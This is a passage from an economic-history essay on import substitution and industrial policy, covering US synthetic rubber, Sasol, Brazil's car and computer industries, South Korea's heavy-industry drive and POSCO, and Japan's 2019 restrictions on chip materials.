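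Even so, the 217,000 tons of synthetic rubber produced in 1943 were just over a third of the 596,000 that the government's expert committee had called for. Field thinks the shortage probably made it impossible to invade France that year, though landing craft were short too. Solo judges the programme a failure by its own targets, and says the Soviet victory at Stalingrad spared the Allies the consequences.

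### Why some of the plants were fast

All these plants had the same government's backing and high priority for materials, but they performed very differently. The alcohol process was relatively simple, and factories abroad had already proved it. The Soviet Union had made butadiene from grain alcohol using the Russian chemist Sergei Lebedev's method. The American alcohol plants started with little trouble and eventually ran at up to 213% of their rated capacity.

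Butyl, a different synthetic rubber that two Standard chemists had discovered in 1937, had no such history. The expert committee called for 60,000 tons in 1943, and Standard made 1,373. The company had to redesign the plant while building it, and did not settle on a satisfactory design until June 1944. The petroleum-based butadiene plants fell between these extremes, and Solo notes that the processes with more development behind them gave less trouble. These plants were late partly because their processes were new and partly because they competed with the aviation fuel programme for equipment and some of the same refinery gases. Still, butyl and the alcohol process both suggest that money and priority speed up construction much more than they speed up learning how to make a new process work.

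Pooling patents saved time too. In December 1941 Standard and the four big tyre companies agreed to share their patents and technical information on rubber. According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, so many American companies had never before agreed to share trade secrets. The US government seized IG Farben's remaining rights, so producers of Buna S paid no royalties. The government also paid for the plants, owned them, and paid companies to run them at cost plus a fixed fee, so the companies did not bear the risk that nobody would buy the rubber after the war.

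These terms gave companies little reason to improve anything, since a company received the same fee whether or not it found a better process. Solo blames this for slow technical progress. Engineers knew of "cold rubber", a better version of Buna S, during the war, but the programme kept the older kind because tyre makers objected to adjusting their equipment and routines. The expert committee had frozen the choice of processes in September 1942 because it feared that changes would cause delay. This was reasonable in an emergency, since supplying the army with tyres in 1943 mattered more than having the best possible tyres in 1945.

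The existing oil and chemical industries helped with some parts of the programme more than others. Styrene caused little difficulty because it was already a commercial product, but refineries had hardly any spare capacity once aviation fuel took priority. Distilleries could convert quickly, and the Depression had left the United States with large grain surpluses. The fastest part of the programme therefore relied on distilling skills and grain that the rest of the war economy could spare.

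### What the rubber cost, and what it could not replace

The US government spent about $700 million on 51 synthetic rubber plants and about $2 million a day to run them. Counting two years of operation, Field puts the total at $2.16 billion, roughly the cost of the atomic bomb project. Wartime output was about 3 billion pounds, so the rubber cost around 72 cents a pound, compared with at most 20 cents for natural rubber before the war. Running costs alone were about 49 cents a pound. The 72-cent figure counts the full cost of building the plants against wartime output, although they became the basis of a profitable peacetime industry.

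Field estimates that buying the same amount of natural rubber before the war and storing it would have cost about $780 million. He assumes the price would have stayed at 20 cents while the United States bought an extra 1.3 million tons, about a year's world output. Growers had spare capacity, but the price would probably have risen. Even at twice the price, the stockpile would have been much cheaper than the plants. But rubber keeps for only three to five years, so a stockpile protects against a short interruption without making a country independent.

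Synthetic rubber did not end the need for natural rubber. Synthetic rubber heats up more as it flexes, so makers of aircraft and large truck tyres used only natural rubber. Government experts had said in 1942 that manufacturers would need at most 10% natural rubber in the mix, but they were using about 30% by the end of the war. In the first half of 1944, unused synthetic rubber piled up because factories couldn't process it as fast as planners had expected. US stocks of natural rubber fell from 634,000 tons in April 1942 to 94,000 in December 1944, and officials expected them to run out in 1946 if the war continued.

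Americans also had to use less rubber. On the advice of the Rubber Survey Committee, the expert group that had frozen the programme, the government imposed a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit and nationwide petrol rationing to save tyres. Germany managed with almost no natural rubber in 1943, but it needed far less rubber and reclaimed a larger share of it. How much a country still needs to import after a substitute arrives therefore depends partly on how much inconvenience and loss of quality it will accept.

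### South Africa and Sasol

The German coal processes spread after the war. According to the US Department of Energy's *Early Days of Coal Research*, by February 1949 the US Bureau of Mines was running a coal hydrogenation plant with help from a few captured German scientists. The plant could make 200 barrels a day. Cheap oil soon ended American interest. South Africa had plenty of cheap coal and no oil of its own, and in 1950 its government founded the company Sasol to make fuel by the Fischer–Tropsch process.

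Sasol bought one type of reactor from German firms and a newer type from the American company Kellogg. Its first plant, at Sasolburg, began production in 1955, but engineers took several more years to get the American reactors working reliably. The plant met only a small share of the country's needs, and for almost two decades the government saw no reason to build another.

The oil shock of 1973 and an embargo by Arab producers over apartheid changed that. In December 1974 the government decided to build a much larger plant, Sasol Two, at Secunda, and it began producing in 1980. Iran had ignored the embargo and supplied most of South Africa's oil, but it stopped after its revolution in 1979. The government immediately ordered Sasol Three, nearly a copy of Sasol Two, on the neighbouring site. Experienced contractors and crews were repeating a design, so the plant started up in 1982, a little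 over three years after the decision, compared with more than five years for Sasol Two.

The two plants cost roughly 6 billion rand, or about $7 billion at the exchange rates of the time. South Africa's secrecy laws concealed its fuel statistics, but most estimates for the 1980s put Sasol's share of the country's liquid fuel between a third and a half. The country still had to buy crude oil for the rest, often secretly and at a premium. Concentrating production again created targets, and in June 1980 the armed wing of the African National Congress bombed fuel tanks at Sasolburg.

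Motorists paid for much of the expansion through fuel levies, and Sasol sold shares to the public in 1979. When oil prices fell in the later 1980s, the government guaranteed Sasol the equivalent of $23 a barrel. Crude sold for well under $20 during much of the 1990s, so the guarantee was often worth several dollars a barrel until the government phased it out around the end of the decade. Oil then became much more expensive, and Sasol made large profits without protection. It eventually met Mill's condition that a protected industry survive on its own, though high oil prices helped at least as much as its own learning. Whether the later profits repaid the earlier costs, as Bastable required, depends heavily on the interest rate.

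### Could the same speed work for a product that keeps improving?

In each of these cases, the government was willing to ignore the market price and used a process that someone had already run. Japan launched a seven-year plan for synthetic fuel in 1937 but had little success with coal hydrogenation, and price was not the only obstacle. Its chemists had done good laboratory work, but its engineers rushed straight to full-scale plants without building intermediate ones, so they never learned how the process behaved at larger scales.

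The products also changed little. An engine could burn much the same petrol in 1955 as in 1950, and Sasol could profit in the 2000s from plants it had designed in the 1970s. Rubber did need a common standard, and according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide, industry and government had not yet chosen one for tyre rubber, or decided which processes to use, in August 1940. Once they chose Buna S, every plant could aim at the same specification for the rest of the war.

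Freezing a design would have been much more costly if foreign producers had been improving rubber as quickly as they later improved memory chips, whose price halved about every eighteen months. A design the United States froze in January 1942 would then have been competing by January 1945 with a product that cost a quarter as much. A government at war might accept that, since synthetic rubber already cost more than three times as much as natural rubber. But the premium on rubber shrank once the plants were paid for and working well, while the price of a frozen chip relative to newer foreign chips would have kept doubling every eighteen months.

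The alternative is to keep changing the design, but then much of the programme resembles butyl, with engineers redesigning plants before they have learned to run them. The American programme was fast because it used the alcohol process, which others had already made work. A country trying to match a product that keeps improving can rely on proven processes only for older versions of it.

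## Import substitution in Latin America, 1930 to 1992

Latin American manufacturers could start quickly because they could buy ready-made machines and, like the American distillers who made butadiene, used proven processes. When the Depression cut the region's export earnings, and again when the Second World War disrupted shipping, local firms began making consumer goods that the region could no longer import. By the 1950s governments had turned what were often emergency restrictions into a development policy, with tariffs, import licences, cheap credit and state-owned companies. Most kept it into the 1980s, and Brazil was still protecting its computer makers in the early 1990s.

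### The easy stage and the hard stage

In the easy stage, a country replaced imported consumer goods such as cloth, shoes and radios. A firm bought foreign machines and materials, often with a licence to use a foreign design, and did the last steps of production itself. Import controls shut out competing products, so the firm had a ready-made market. *The Political Economy of Import-Substituting Industrialization in Latin America* (Hirschman, 1968) describes the boom that often followed. Sales grew quickly while domestic goods were displacing imports, then only as fast as the country's income. By then, many firms had idle capacity because low duties on machinery had encouraged them to order too much.

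Firms in the first industrial countries had to design and build much of their own equipment because nobody was selling it, so they learned to make machines while learning to make cloth. Hirschman argues that Latin America industrialised more smoothly but learned less from doing so. In his view, only Brazil in the 1950s, where steel, chemicals and capital goods all grew fast, came close to the sudden industrial spurts of Germany, Russia and Japan.

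In the hard stage, countries had to make intermediate goods, such as steel, chemicals and components, and then the machines. Some of these needed large plants and skills that no local firm had. The firms that had grown in the easy stage were also an obstacle. A manufacturer using imported parts could buy from any country, and had good reason to fear that a single domestic supplier would charge more for worse parts. It also profited from the gap between a high tariff on its product and a low one on its inputs, and would lose some of that profit if the government protected a domestic parts maker. Hirschman notes that Mexico had car assembly plants for decades but made no engines locally until the government forced the change in the 1960s.

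A manufacturer might overcome this reluctance by making the inputs itself, since it would then earn the supplier's profit too. Hirschman thought this more likely in metalworking or chemicals, where the techniques are related, than in machinery.

### The foreign exchange constraint

The mix of imports changed as factories opened. By rough estimates, the share of Brazil's supply that was imported fell between 1949 and 1959 from about a tenth to 2% for consumer goods, from a quarter to 12% for intermediate goods, and from 60% to a third for capital goods. The share for capital goods fell to around a tenth in the recession of the mid-1960s, when firms were investing little, and recovered in the boom that followed. Mexico still imported about half of its capital goods at the end of the 1960s, but only about a twentieth of its consumer goods.

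Total imports fell much less than these shares suggest, because the new factories needed foreign parts and materials for as long as they ran. Irwin reports that in 1957 Prebisch's Economic Commission for Latin America wrote that import substitution "changes, rather than reduces, the demand for imports". It concluded that a country would have to export more raw materials to pay for its new industries.

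The change also left countries more exposed when exports fell. Suppose a country earns 100 from exports and spends 60 on imported consumer goods and 40 on imported machines. If its earnings drop to 80, it can cut consumer goods to 40 and keep its few factories running. After the easy stage, it might spend 10 on consumer goods, 50 on parts and materials, and 40 on machines. If earnings then drop to 80, cutting all consumer goods saves only 10, and the country must either build fewer factories or leave existing ones short of parts. Economists call this limit the foreign exchange constraint, because a country may have labour and savings to spare but lack the dollars to put them to use.

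Governments made the constraint tighter by keeping their currencies overvalued. Exporters had to sell the dollars they earned to the central bank for less than they were worth, and manufacturers with import licences could buy them cheaply. According to Hirschman, this lasted because few people noticed that the exchange rate had the same effect as taxing exports to subsidise industry, which landowners and merchants who exported raw materials would have blocked if it had been done openly. The overvalued currency also kept manufacturers from exporting profitably. It made foreign machines cheap, which helped the easy stage of import substitution but held back the hard stage by making it harder for local machine makers to find customers.

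### How much protection did industry get?

Little, Scitovsky and Scott's *Industry and Trade in Some Developing Countries* (1970) and Balassa's *The Structure of Protection in Developing Countries* (1971), two of the books that turned economists against import substitution, measured its effects by calculating effective rates of protection. Both books used each industry's tariffs, or compared domestic and foreign prices where import bans made the tariff a poor guide. They then used input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how much of the price was value added.

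| Average effective rate for manufacturing | Little and colleagues | Balassa |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1958 | 162% | – |
| Brazil, 1966 | 118% | 113% |
| Chile, 1961 | – | 182% |
| Mexico, 1960 | 27% | 26% |
| Pakistan, 1963–64 | 271% | 271% |

Brazil's protection thus more than doubled its manufacturers' value added. Mexico protected its industry far less, so industrialising did not require high protection. These figures are averages, and protection varied widely between industries. Prebisch complained in 1963 that tariffs above 500% were not uncommon. Balassa found no plan behind the variation and, in a passage Irwin quotes, called protection "the historical result of actions taken at different times and for different reasons".

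Some industries had negative value added at world prices, as in the Pakistani case. Suppose a good sells for 100 abroad, but a domestic factory uses 105 of imported inputs to make it, because it wastes material or buys parts in small, expensive lots. If an import ban lets the factory charge 180, it has 75 left for wages and profit, and it looks profitable to its owner. But the country is spending 105 in foreign currency to avoid spending 100. The usual formula gives such a factory an effective rate of protection of minus 1,600%, which looks like a heavy penalty even though the factory could not exist without protection. Economists therefore had to list these industries separately.

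### Brazil's car industry

Brazil made the region's most determined attempt at the hard stage of import substitution in cars. By the mid-1950s it had made imported cars almost unaffordable. In January 1956 a dollar cost 73 cruzeiros on the free market, but an importer of passenger cars had to pay about 323, according to Nebelung's *The Establishment and Development of the Automotive Industry in Brazil* (1968). Nebelung was a purchasing manager at Volkswagen, so he had an interest in making the industry look good.

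Laws of August 1956 and February 1957 set how much of each vehicle's weight had to come from Brazil, and by when. Only carmakers that committed to the schedule could keep importing parts. Volkswagen's progress differed sharply between its vans and its cars.

| Local content, % of weight | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required of light commercial vehicles by July | 50 | 65 | 75 | 90 |
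| Volkswagen vans | 50 | 65 | 84 | 93 |
| Required of cars by July | 50 | 65 | 85 | 90–95 |
| Volkswagen cars | 26 | 26 | 54 | 90 |

Volkswagen considered the schedule for cars unrealistic and in December 1957 won approval for a slower one. It still reached 90% local content in 1960, within four years of the first law, and 99.9% in 1965. It began with tyres, batteries, seats and other parts that Brazilian firms already made, and left the engine, axles and transmission until its own works could produce them. The whole industry's output rose from 31,000 vehicles in 1957 to 191,000 in 1962.

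Foreign companies did most of this, and the government had to persuade them to come. *Determinants of firm entry into the Brazilian automobile manufacturing industry, 1956-1968*, which draws on archives and interviews, concludes that the companies invested because the government made both its deadlines and its threat to close the market credible. The government also let them bring in machinery duty-free as part of their investment and buy foreign currency for parts at favourable rates, and the state-owned Banco do Brasil carried the exchange risk on imported kits. By the end of 1965 Volkswagen had more than $100 million of fixed assets in Brazil. About 70% of that was machinery, tools and equipment, much of it from Germany.

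Skills came from abroad as well. In 1957 Volkswagen's Brazilian company had 415 employees, 41% of them foreigners or naturalised immigrants. By 1966 it had 12,000 employees, and that share had fallen to 10%. Engineers in Germany still drew up new designs, and German laboratories kept testing samples of Brazilian parts. The company also benefited from São Paulo's existing foundries, forges and plastics firms, many of German origin. But Brazilian labour law discouraged companies from keeping the people they had trained. Severance pay doubled after ten years with one employer, and Nebelung claims that companies therefore dismissed practically everyone, including skilled workers, after eight or nine.

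The 99.9% figure therefore covers only the origin of the metal, glass and rubber, not the imported machines that shaped them or the German engineers who designed the car. Even by value, Volkswagen's imports averaged only about 8% of its purchases between 1957 and 1965, which was low for such a young industry.

Buyers paid for the speed through higher prices. Nebelung acknowledges that a Volkswagen cost much more in Brazil than in Germany, and blames low output, expensive local parts and taxes. Baranson's *Automotive industries in developing countries* likewise attributes most of such industries' inefficiency to making components on a small scale. Brazil had made this worse by admitting too many companies. Eleven shared a market of 186,000 vehicles in 1965, and Volkswagen made about 75,000 of those, which left the others with an average of 11,000 each. Time's *Latin America Too Many Auto Plants*,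 from the early 1960s, counted close to 50 car producers in Latin America, compared with five major ones in the United States, and Chile had about a dozen in a market far smaller than Brazil's.

Nebelung estimates that local vehicle production saved Brazil more than $2 billion in foreign currency between 1957 and 1965. He assumes that Brazilians would otherwise have imported all 1.2 million vehicles, but the government would never have allowed that. A fairer estimate would count only the vehicles Brazil would have imported, then subtract the cost of imported machines and parts and the dividends and fees that companies sent home.

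In *Engines of Growth*, Shapiro nevertheless judges the plan very successful, and it was very successful at starting an industry. The industry has lasted, and Brazil became a substantial exporter of cars. But the industry was slow to keep up with foreign models. Volkswagen was still making the Beetle in Brazil in 1986, eight years after production in Germany had ended. Nebelung himself thought Brazil's example suited "only very rare situations", since few poor countries had such a large market or so many existing workshops.

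### Brazil's protected computer market

Foreign companies had built Brazil's car industry, but the country tried to develop a computer industry without them. From 1977 the military government reserved the minicomputer and microcomputer markets for Brazilian firms. The American companies IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes in Brazil, but not microcomputers. The government later extended protection to many other devices and components. It wanted technological independence, not just local assembly of foreign designs under foreign control.

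Brazilian firms learned to make computers by taking foreign machines apart and copying them, at first Apple computers and others, then mostly the IBM PC. Output grew from 614 microcomputers in 1980 to about 183,000 in 1986. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993) compares these machines with foreign ones, using prices from the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* for 513 Brazilian models between October 1984 and July 1992.

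Luzio and Greenstein estimated how much buyers paid for each feature of a computer, such as memory, disk capacity and a faster processor. A 1990 computer did far more than a 1984 one, so comparing average prices would be misleading. Their approach, called the hedonic method, let them estimate what a machine with the same features would have cost in different years and compare the result with a similar study of American computers.

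Brazilian computers improved quickly. Before 1990, the price of a machine with given features fell by 4 to 7% a quarter, depending on whether it was measured in dollars or in inflation-adjusted local currency. But American prices were falling too, and Brazil remained three to five years behind. By one estimate, a Brazilian buyer in 1985 got the same performance for the price as an American in mid-1981, and by 1990 the gap was more than five years. The summary of the 1993 paper puts Brazilian prices 70 to 100% above foreign ones, but the paper's yearly figures imply that the premium fell from 87% in 1984 to 27% in 1988. Official exchange rates, which the government sometimes froze, make any single year's price comparison unreliable and also affect the estimated lag.

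To estimate the cost to buyers, Luzio and Greenstein added up what people overpaid and the value of the computers they would have bought at the lower price. They assumed that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 1.5%. For 1984 to 1988, the loss came to $716 million, or 33% of what buyers spent on legal computers. In the published version (1995), they lowered the percentage to nearly 20%. Part of the buyers' loss was profit for the protected firms, not a loss to the country. But neither estimate includes the harm to businesses that put off buying computers. Brazilian exporters, including carmakers, needed computer-controlled machine tools and found the restrictions a growing handicap.

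Protection hurt the computer makers too. Local content rules forced them to buy components such as transistors, capacitors and picture tubes from Brazilian suppliers, at two to five times world prices. Their market was also too small for them to learn much from production. In 1990 Brazil's legal producers made about 99,000 microcomputers. The ten largest firms made around 80% of these, an average of about 8,000 each. Many customers bought from smugglers, who by one newspaper estimate supplied 65% of the PC market in 1991. The large companies and government offices that inspectors could easily check had to buy Brazilian computers.

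President Fernando Collor took office in 1990 and promised to end the restrictions by the close of 1992. Brazilian firms cut their prices sharply and dropped their least efficient models, and several firms declined steeply. The price of a computer with given features began to fall about twice as fast as before. Firms could evidently have charged less earlier, though the policy's defenders could reply that the firms had learned to make computers only because of it. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits the policy with developing local technological ability and holding back foreign companies for more than a decade. The computer industry then lost much of that ability. Many engineers lost their jobs, and Luzio and Greenstein report that those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals.

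### What the policy's defenders could claim

Latin America grew fast while it was protecting its industries. Between 1950 and 1980 income per head more than doubled across the region and roughly tripled in Brazil. Cherif and Hasanov (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Protectionism*, find that Brazil's manufacturing value added per head, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 6% a year from 1965 to 1980. That was fast by most standards, but South Korea, which pushed its manufacturers to export, grew by 15%. After 1980 manufacturing stagnated in much of the developing world. These figures don't show how much of Latin America's growth import substitution caused. World trade was booming for most of the period, and Brazil's fastest years, from 1968 to 1973, followed reforms that made exporting more profitable. Protected prices also make industrial output look more valuable than it would be on the world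 market.

In 1968, when opinion was turning against import substitution, Hirschman objected to the claim that the policy was bound to run out of opportunities, though he had been sceptical of the policy himself in the 1950s. The argument for that claim was roughly that a car factory buys hundreds of different parts, so the market for any one of them is smaller than the market for cars. But the plants that make parts and materials need to be larger than those that assemble the final product. A country would therefore reach a point where nothing else was worth making at home.

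Hirschman rejected both steps. Many industries use the same steel, glass and paper, so the combined demand for a material can exceed the demand for any single final product. Plants also do not always get larger further back in the chain, since many makers of machine tools, even in the United States, were small. He compared industrialisation to climbing a mountain with a few steep stretches. A government could usefully help an industry such as steel past one of these, and smaller suppliers would then follow more easily. His account fits Brazilian cars well, since they drew in a large parts industry, but it fits computers less well, since their makers also shared components but could not buy them at anything near the world price.

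Hirschman was also optimistic about exports. Germany and the United States had protected industries that went on to sell abroad, so protection alone could not explain why Latin America's had not. He thought the reason was political. An industrialist who wants to export has to pay for research, packaging and a sales force years before seeing a profit, and Latin American governments changed exchange rates and taxes too often to make that a sensible risk. He suggested tying tax breaks to export targets, in the way Brazil had enforced local content in cars. Brazil adopted such a programme in 1972, and its carmakers began to export in quantity.

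Thirty years later, in 1998, the economist Henry Bruton, another long-standing sympathiser, was more critical. According to Irwin, he conceded that "import substitution as implemented failed" because it had discouraged firms from learning and building up knowledge, but he did not think this discredited the basic idea. Whether firms learn is a more useful test than the self-sufficiency rate, since knowledge remains after a government lifts protection. But the test offers a government little help in advance. Brazil's computer policy made technological learning a central aim and still left firms years behind.

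The aircraft maker Embraer shows the kind of learning Bruton had in mind. Brazil's air force had set up a research centre in the 1940s and an engineering school in 1950, with help from professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The government founded Embraer in 1969 to build a small passenger plane that engineers at the centre had designed. It gave the company military orders and protected it from imported light aircraft. Embraer also made American light aircraft and an Italian military jet under licence. It lost a lot of money in the early 1990s, and the government privatised it in 1994, but it later became the world's third-largest maker of commercial jets.

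Embraer differed from the computer makers in two ways that probably mattered. It sold planes abroad from the mid-1970s, which gave it more customers to learn from than Brazil could provide. It also imported engines and electronics and concentrated on designing and assembling the aircraft, whereas the computer firms had to use expensive local components. Embraer became competitive while still depending on foreign suppliers for some of the most difficult parts. The skills also took decades to build, as the school was founded nineteen years before the company.

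### Did import substitution cause the debt crisis?

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep paying its foreign debt. Banks stopped lending to most of Latin America, and governments spent much of the decade cutting imports to save dollars to pay their creditors. Many governments also dismantled trade barriers during this period, often as a condition of new loans. The timing made it natural to blame import substitution for the crisis.

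The immediate causes of the 1982 debt crisis were mostly heavy borrowing and changes in the world economy, rather than protection. After oil prices rose in 1973, oil exporters deposited large sums in Western banks, which readily lent the money to Latin America. Mexico borrowed against oil revenue that it expected to keep rising. Most of the loans carried floating interest rates, so payments rose steeply when the US Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation after 1979. The recession that followed reduced the prices of Latin America's raw materials. Chile is strong evidence against blaming protection alone. It had cut almost all its tariffs to 10% by 1979, yet its output fell by more than a tenth in 1982 after private firms and banks had borrowed heavily abroad.

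Import substitution did leave countries less able to withstand these shocks. Decades of overvalued currencies had kept exports small, so a given debt was much larger relative to a country's export earnings. South Korea also borrowed heavily, but its exports brought in enough to keep paying. In such crises, according to Cherif and Hasanov, governments could no longer afford to support protected firms, a cheaper currency made the firms' imported inputs more expensive, and many went bankrupt, losing much of what they had learned.

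In Brazil, import substitution added more directly to foreign debt. After the oil shock, the government borrowed abroad to build up domestic production of machinery, steel, chemicals and energy, the hard stage of import substitution. The new plants replaced some imports in the early 1980s, and Brazil moved from a trade deficit in 1980 to a surplus of about $13 billion in 1984, although recession and devaluation accounted for part of the change. Much of that surplus went to interest on the debt.

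## South Korea's heavy industry drive and its 2019 dispute with Japan

South Korea moved into steel, machinery and chemicals in the same decade as Brazil, but expected its new industries to export almost from the start rather than sell mainly in a protected home market. Its Heavy and Chemical Industry drive, which ran from 1973 to 1979, built up industries such as steel and shipbuilding that later competed with Japan's. Forty years after the drive ended, a Japanese licensing rule threatened the supply of three materials that South Korea's chip and display makers needed.

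### Steel before weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon declared that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support, and South Korea feared that American troops would leave. North Korea had spent the 1960s building an arms industry, while the South had none. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) recounts that the South's early attempts to make weapons failed partly because the materials were not good enough. Planners therefore decided to start with materials. A steelworks could supply arms factories later and sell abroad in the meantime, which would let it operate at an efficient scale. Foreign lenders also objected less to steel projects than to weapons projects.

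President Park Chung-hee announced the drive in January 1973. It covered steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. According to KEI's *Industrial Policy*, Park wanted exports to reach $10 billion a year by the early 1980s, and they reached that level in 1977. The planners also wanted heavy industry to supply half of all exports by 1980, but it didn't do so until 1983.

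The government supported the six industries mainly through credit. About half of all domestic lending consisted of "policy loans", which the government directed to uses it favoured, at interest rates averaging five percentage points below those on ordinary loans. After 1973 it steered many of these loans to the six industries. Firms in these industries could also choose between a five-year tax holiday, a tax credit worth 8% of their spending on machinery, and a special depreciation allowance.

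Import policy also favoured these industries, mainly by making their inputs cheaper. Key industries were exempt from about 80% of the duties on their imports, which raised their effective rate of protection without letting them charge more at home. Tariffs on competing imports did not rise much and were lower on average than those protecting other industries.

The exemptions hurt domestic suppliers, who had to compete with duty-free imports. In *Manufacturing revolutions*, a VoxDev summary of his work, Lane estimates that an industry's output fell by about 0.7% for each additional 1% of its output that went directly to the targeted industries. South Korea sought independence in steel and machinery but was willing to depend on foreign suppliers for much of what went into making them.

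### POSCO

The steelmaker POSCO shows how this worked, although the government founded it in 1968, before the drive. A group of Western firms was supposed to finance and build its first mill, at Pohang. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". Both the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked the project. Their doubts were reasonable, since the country had little capital and would have to import iron ore and coking coal.

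The government turned to Japan, which supplied roughly $120 million for the first stage, much of it from money promised when the two countries restored relations in 1965. Japanese steelmakers helped plan the works and choose the equipment, and trained Korean engineers and operators in their own mills. Construction began in April 1970, and the mill, South Korea's first large one, opened 39 months later, in July 1973, with a capacity of about a million tonnes a year. Magnitogorsk had taken much longer, but POSCO started with a smaller plant and had experienced teachers throughout. By 1983 POSCO had enlarged the Pohang works to about nine million tonnes a year.

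POSCO did more of the engineering itself with each expansion. In the early 1980s, when it planned a second works at Gwangyang, Japanese steelmakers were reluctant to help a company that now competed with them. POSCO bought much of the equipment in Europe instead, and Gwangyang began production in 1987. By then POSCO knew enough to choose among suppliers and work with unfamiliar ones. It still imported its ore and coal, but it could buy both from several countries.

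### What the drive achieved

POSCO might have been an exception, so Lane tested whether the drive worked more generally. He used industrial surveys from 1967 to 1986 to compare the industries named in the drive's laws with the rest of manufacturing, and measured how far the gap between the two groups had moved from its 1972 level. For example, if targeted output tripled while other output rose by half, the relative gain would be 100%. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973, which makes it more plausible that they would have kept doing so without the drive.

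Lane finds that targeted industries increased their output by more than 100% relative to other industries. Their output per worker rose over 15% more, and their prices ended up nearly 10% lower. They also became about 10 percentage points more likely to have a comparative advantage, which Lane defines as making up a larger share of South Korea's exports than of the world's. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other targeted products also expanded.

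After Park's assassination in October 1979, his successors ended the special loan rates and evened out the tax breaks. The gap in output remained until at least 1986, and the export advantage kept growing. The industries seem to have met Mill's condition that they survive without protection. Growth only while subsidized would have been much weaker evidence, since almost any industry grows when the government pays for its factories.

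South Korea's planners borrowed parts of Japan's plan from a decade earlier, so they may have picked industries that were about to grow anyway. Lane therefore also compares the targeted industries with the same industries in other countries, and the Korean ones still stand out. He finds no sign that investment in the untargeted industries fell, which would have made the targeted ones look better than they were. But comparing industries cannot show whether the drive met Bastable's condition that the country as a whole gain more than it spent.

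Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, followed individual firms and found that those with subsidised loans were still larger 30 years after the subsidies ended. Firms that supplied them also gained, whereas Lane found that upstream industries lost. Choi and Levchenko then modelled the whole economy and estimated that South Korea's welfare would have been 3 to 4% lower without the drive. An earlier draft had put the loss at 22 to 31%. Most of the gain from the drive came from learning by doing. The firms' growth is better evidence than the national estimate, which depends heavily on the model.

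There is also good evidence of waste. NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021) summarises a study of factories by Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin, which found that individual plants became more productive, getting more from the same labour and capital, but the targeted industries as a whole did not. Too much of the money went to less productive plants, perhaps because the government favoured the chaebol, South Korea's large family-owned business groups. If it had gone to the right plants, productivity in the targeted industries and regions would have been 40% higher in 1980. By the end of the 1970s some new machinery plants were largely idle. The drive evidently created lasting industries, but at a higher cost than necessary.

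### Japan restricts three materials

The drive had included electronics, and by 2018 chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports. Japanese companies still supplied many of the chemicals used to make them. On 1 July 2019 the Japanese government announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each South Korean order of any of three materials. The first was hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to clean silicon wafers and etch away unwanted material. The second was photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used in lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers with light. The third was fluorinated polyimide, a film for phone displays.

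The rule let officials delay or refuse any order, but it was not a ban. Japan said South Korea had been careless about the resale of sensitive goods. The press mostly saw the rule as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers (Makioka and Zhang, 2024, *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*).

South Korea bought about $510 million of goods from Japan in 2018 in the categories containing these materials, according to customs figures. That was about 0.4% of the value of its chip exports, so saving money on imports could not have justified the trouble of replacing them. The materials mattered because a chip factory cannot run without hydrogen fluoride or photoresist.

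Estimates of how much came from Japan vary with the definition. The logistics company DHL reproduces trade association figures for the first five months of 2019. Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* compares 2019 with 2022, and SemiMedia (2025) gives a later figure for photoresist.

| Japan's share of South Korean imports | Hydrogen fluoride | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide |
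|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2019 (DHL) | 44% | 92% | 94% |
| 2019 (Asia Economy) | 32% | 88% | 43% |
| 2022 (Asia Economy) | 8% | 77% | 33% |
| 2024 (SemiMedia) | – | 65% | – |

SemiMedia puts the 2018 photoresist share at 93%, so its 2024 figure is best compared with the top row. Makioka and Zhang use a broader customs category for polyimide and get only 21% for 2018. These figures are shares of imports, so they leave out whatever South Korean factories made.

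### Three different outcomes

South Korea came closest to replacing Japanese imports with its own production in hydrogen fluoride. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the restrictions cut Japan's exports of it to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. Chipmakers bought more from Taiwan and the United States while South Korean producers expanded. By June 2020 SK Materials had built a 15-ton plant for the gas, according to Aju Daily, and ETNews reports that Soulbrain doubled its planned output of the high-purity liquid. Japan licensed its two main producers of the liquid again within about six months, but they did not recover their old share. Japan's share had already fallen from 72% in 2010 before the restrictions, according to Wccftech's *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry*, so South Korea had a head start. Some of the American supply may have been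 Japanese, since an earlier version of Makioka and Zhang's paper found that Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose.

The new plants replaced Japanese refiners but still depended on China for a raw material. Soulbrain and other South Korean companies buy a basic form of hydrogen fluoride and refine it into etching material for chipmakers. In spring 2026, after the war in Iran disrupted sulphur supplies and China restricted exports, the price of hydrogen fluoride rose by as much as 130% from the start of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers brace for hydrogen fluoride pricing shock*.

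Of the photoresists, Japan restricted only those for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips. EUV resist was less than 1% of its customs category by weight but cost about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, compared with about $150 for the average Japanese photoresist. South Korea's total photoresist imports from Japan therefore hardly changed. But the value of its imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold in one quarter, while their weight changed much less. Samsung was buying EUV resist there from a joint venture between IMEC, a Belgian research centre, and JSR, a Japanese photoresist maker, so it avoided the Japanese government's restrictions but still relied on a Japanese company.

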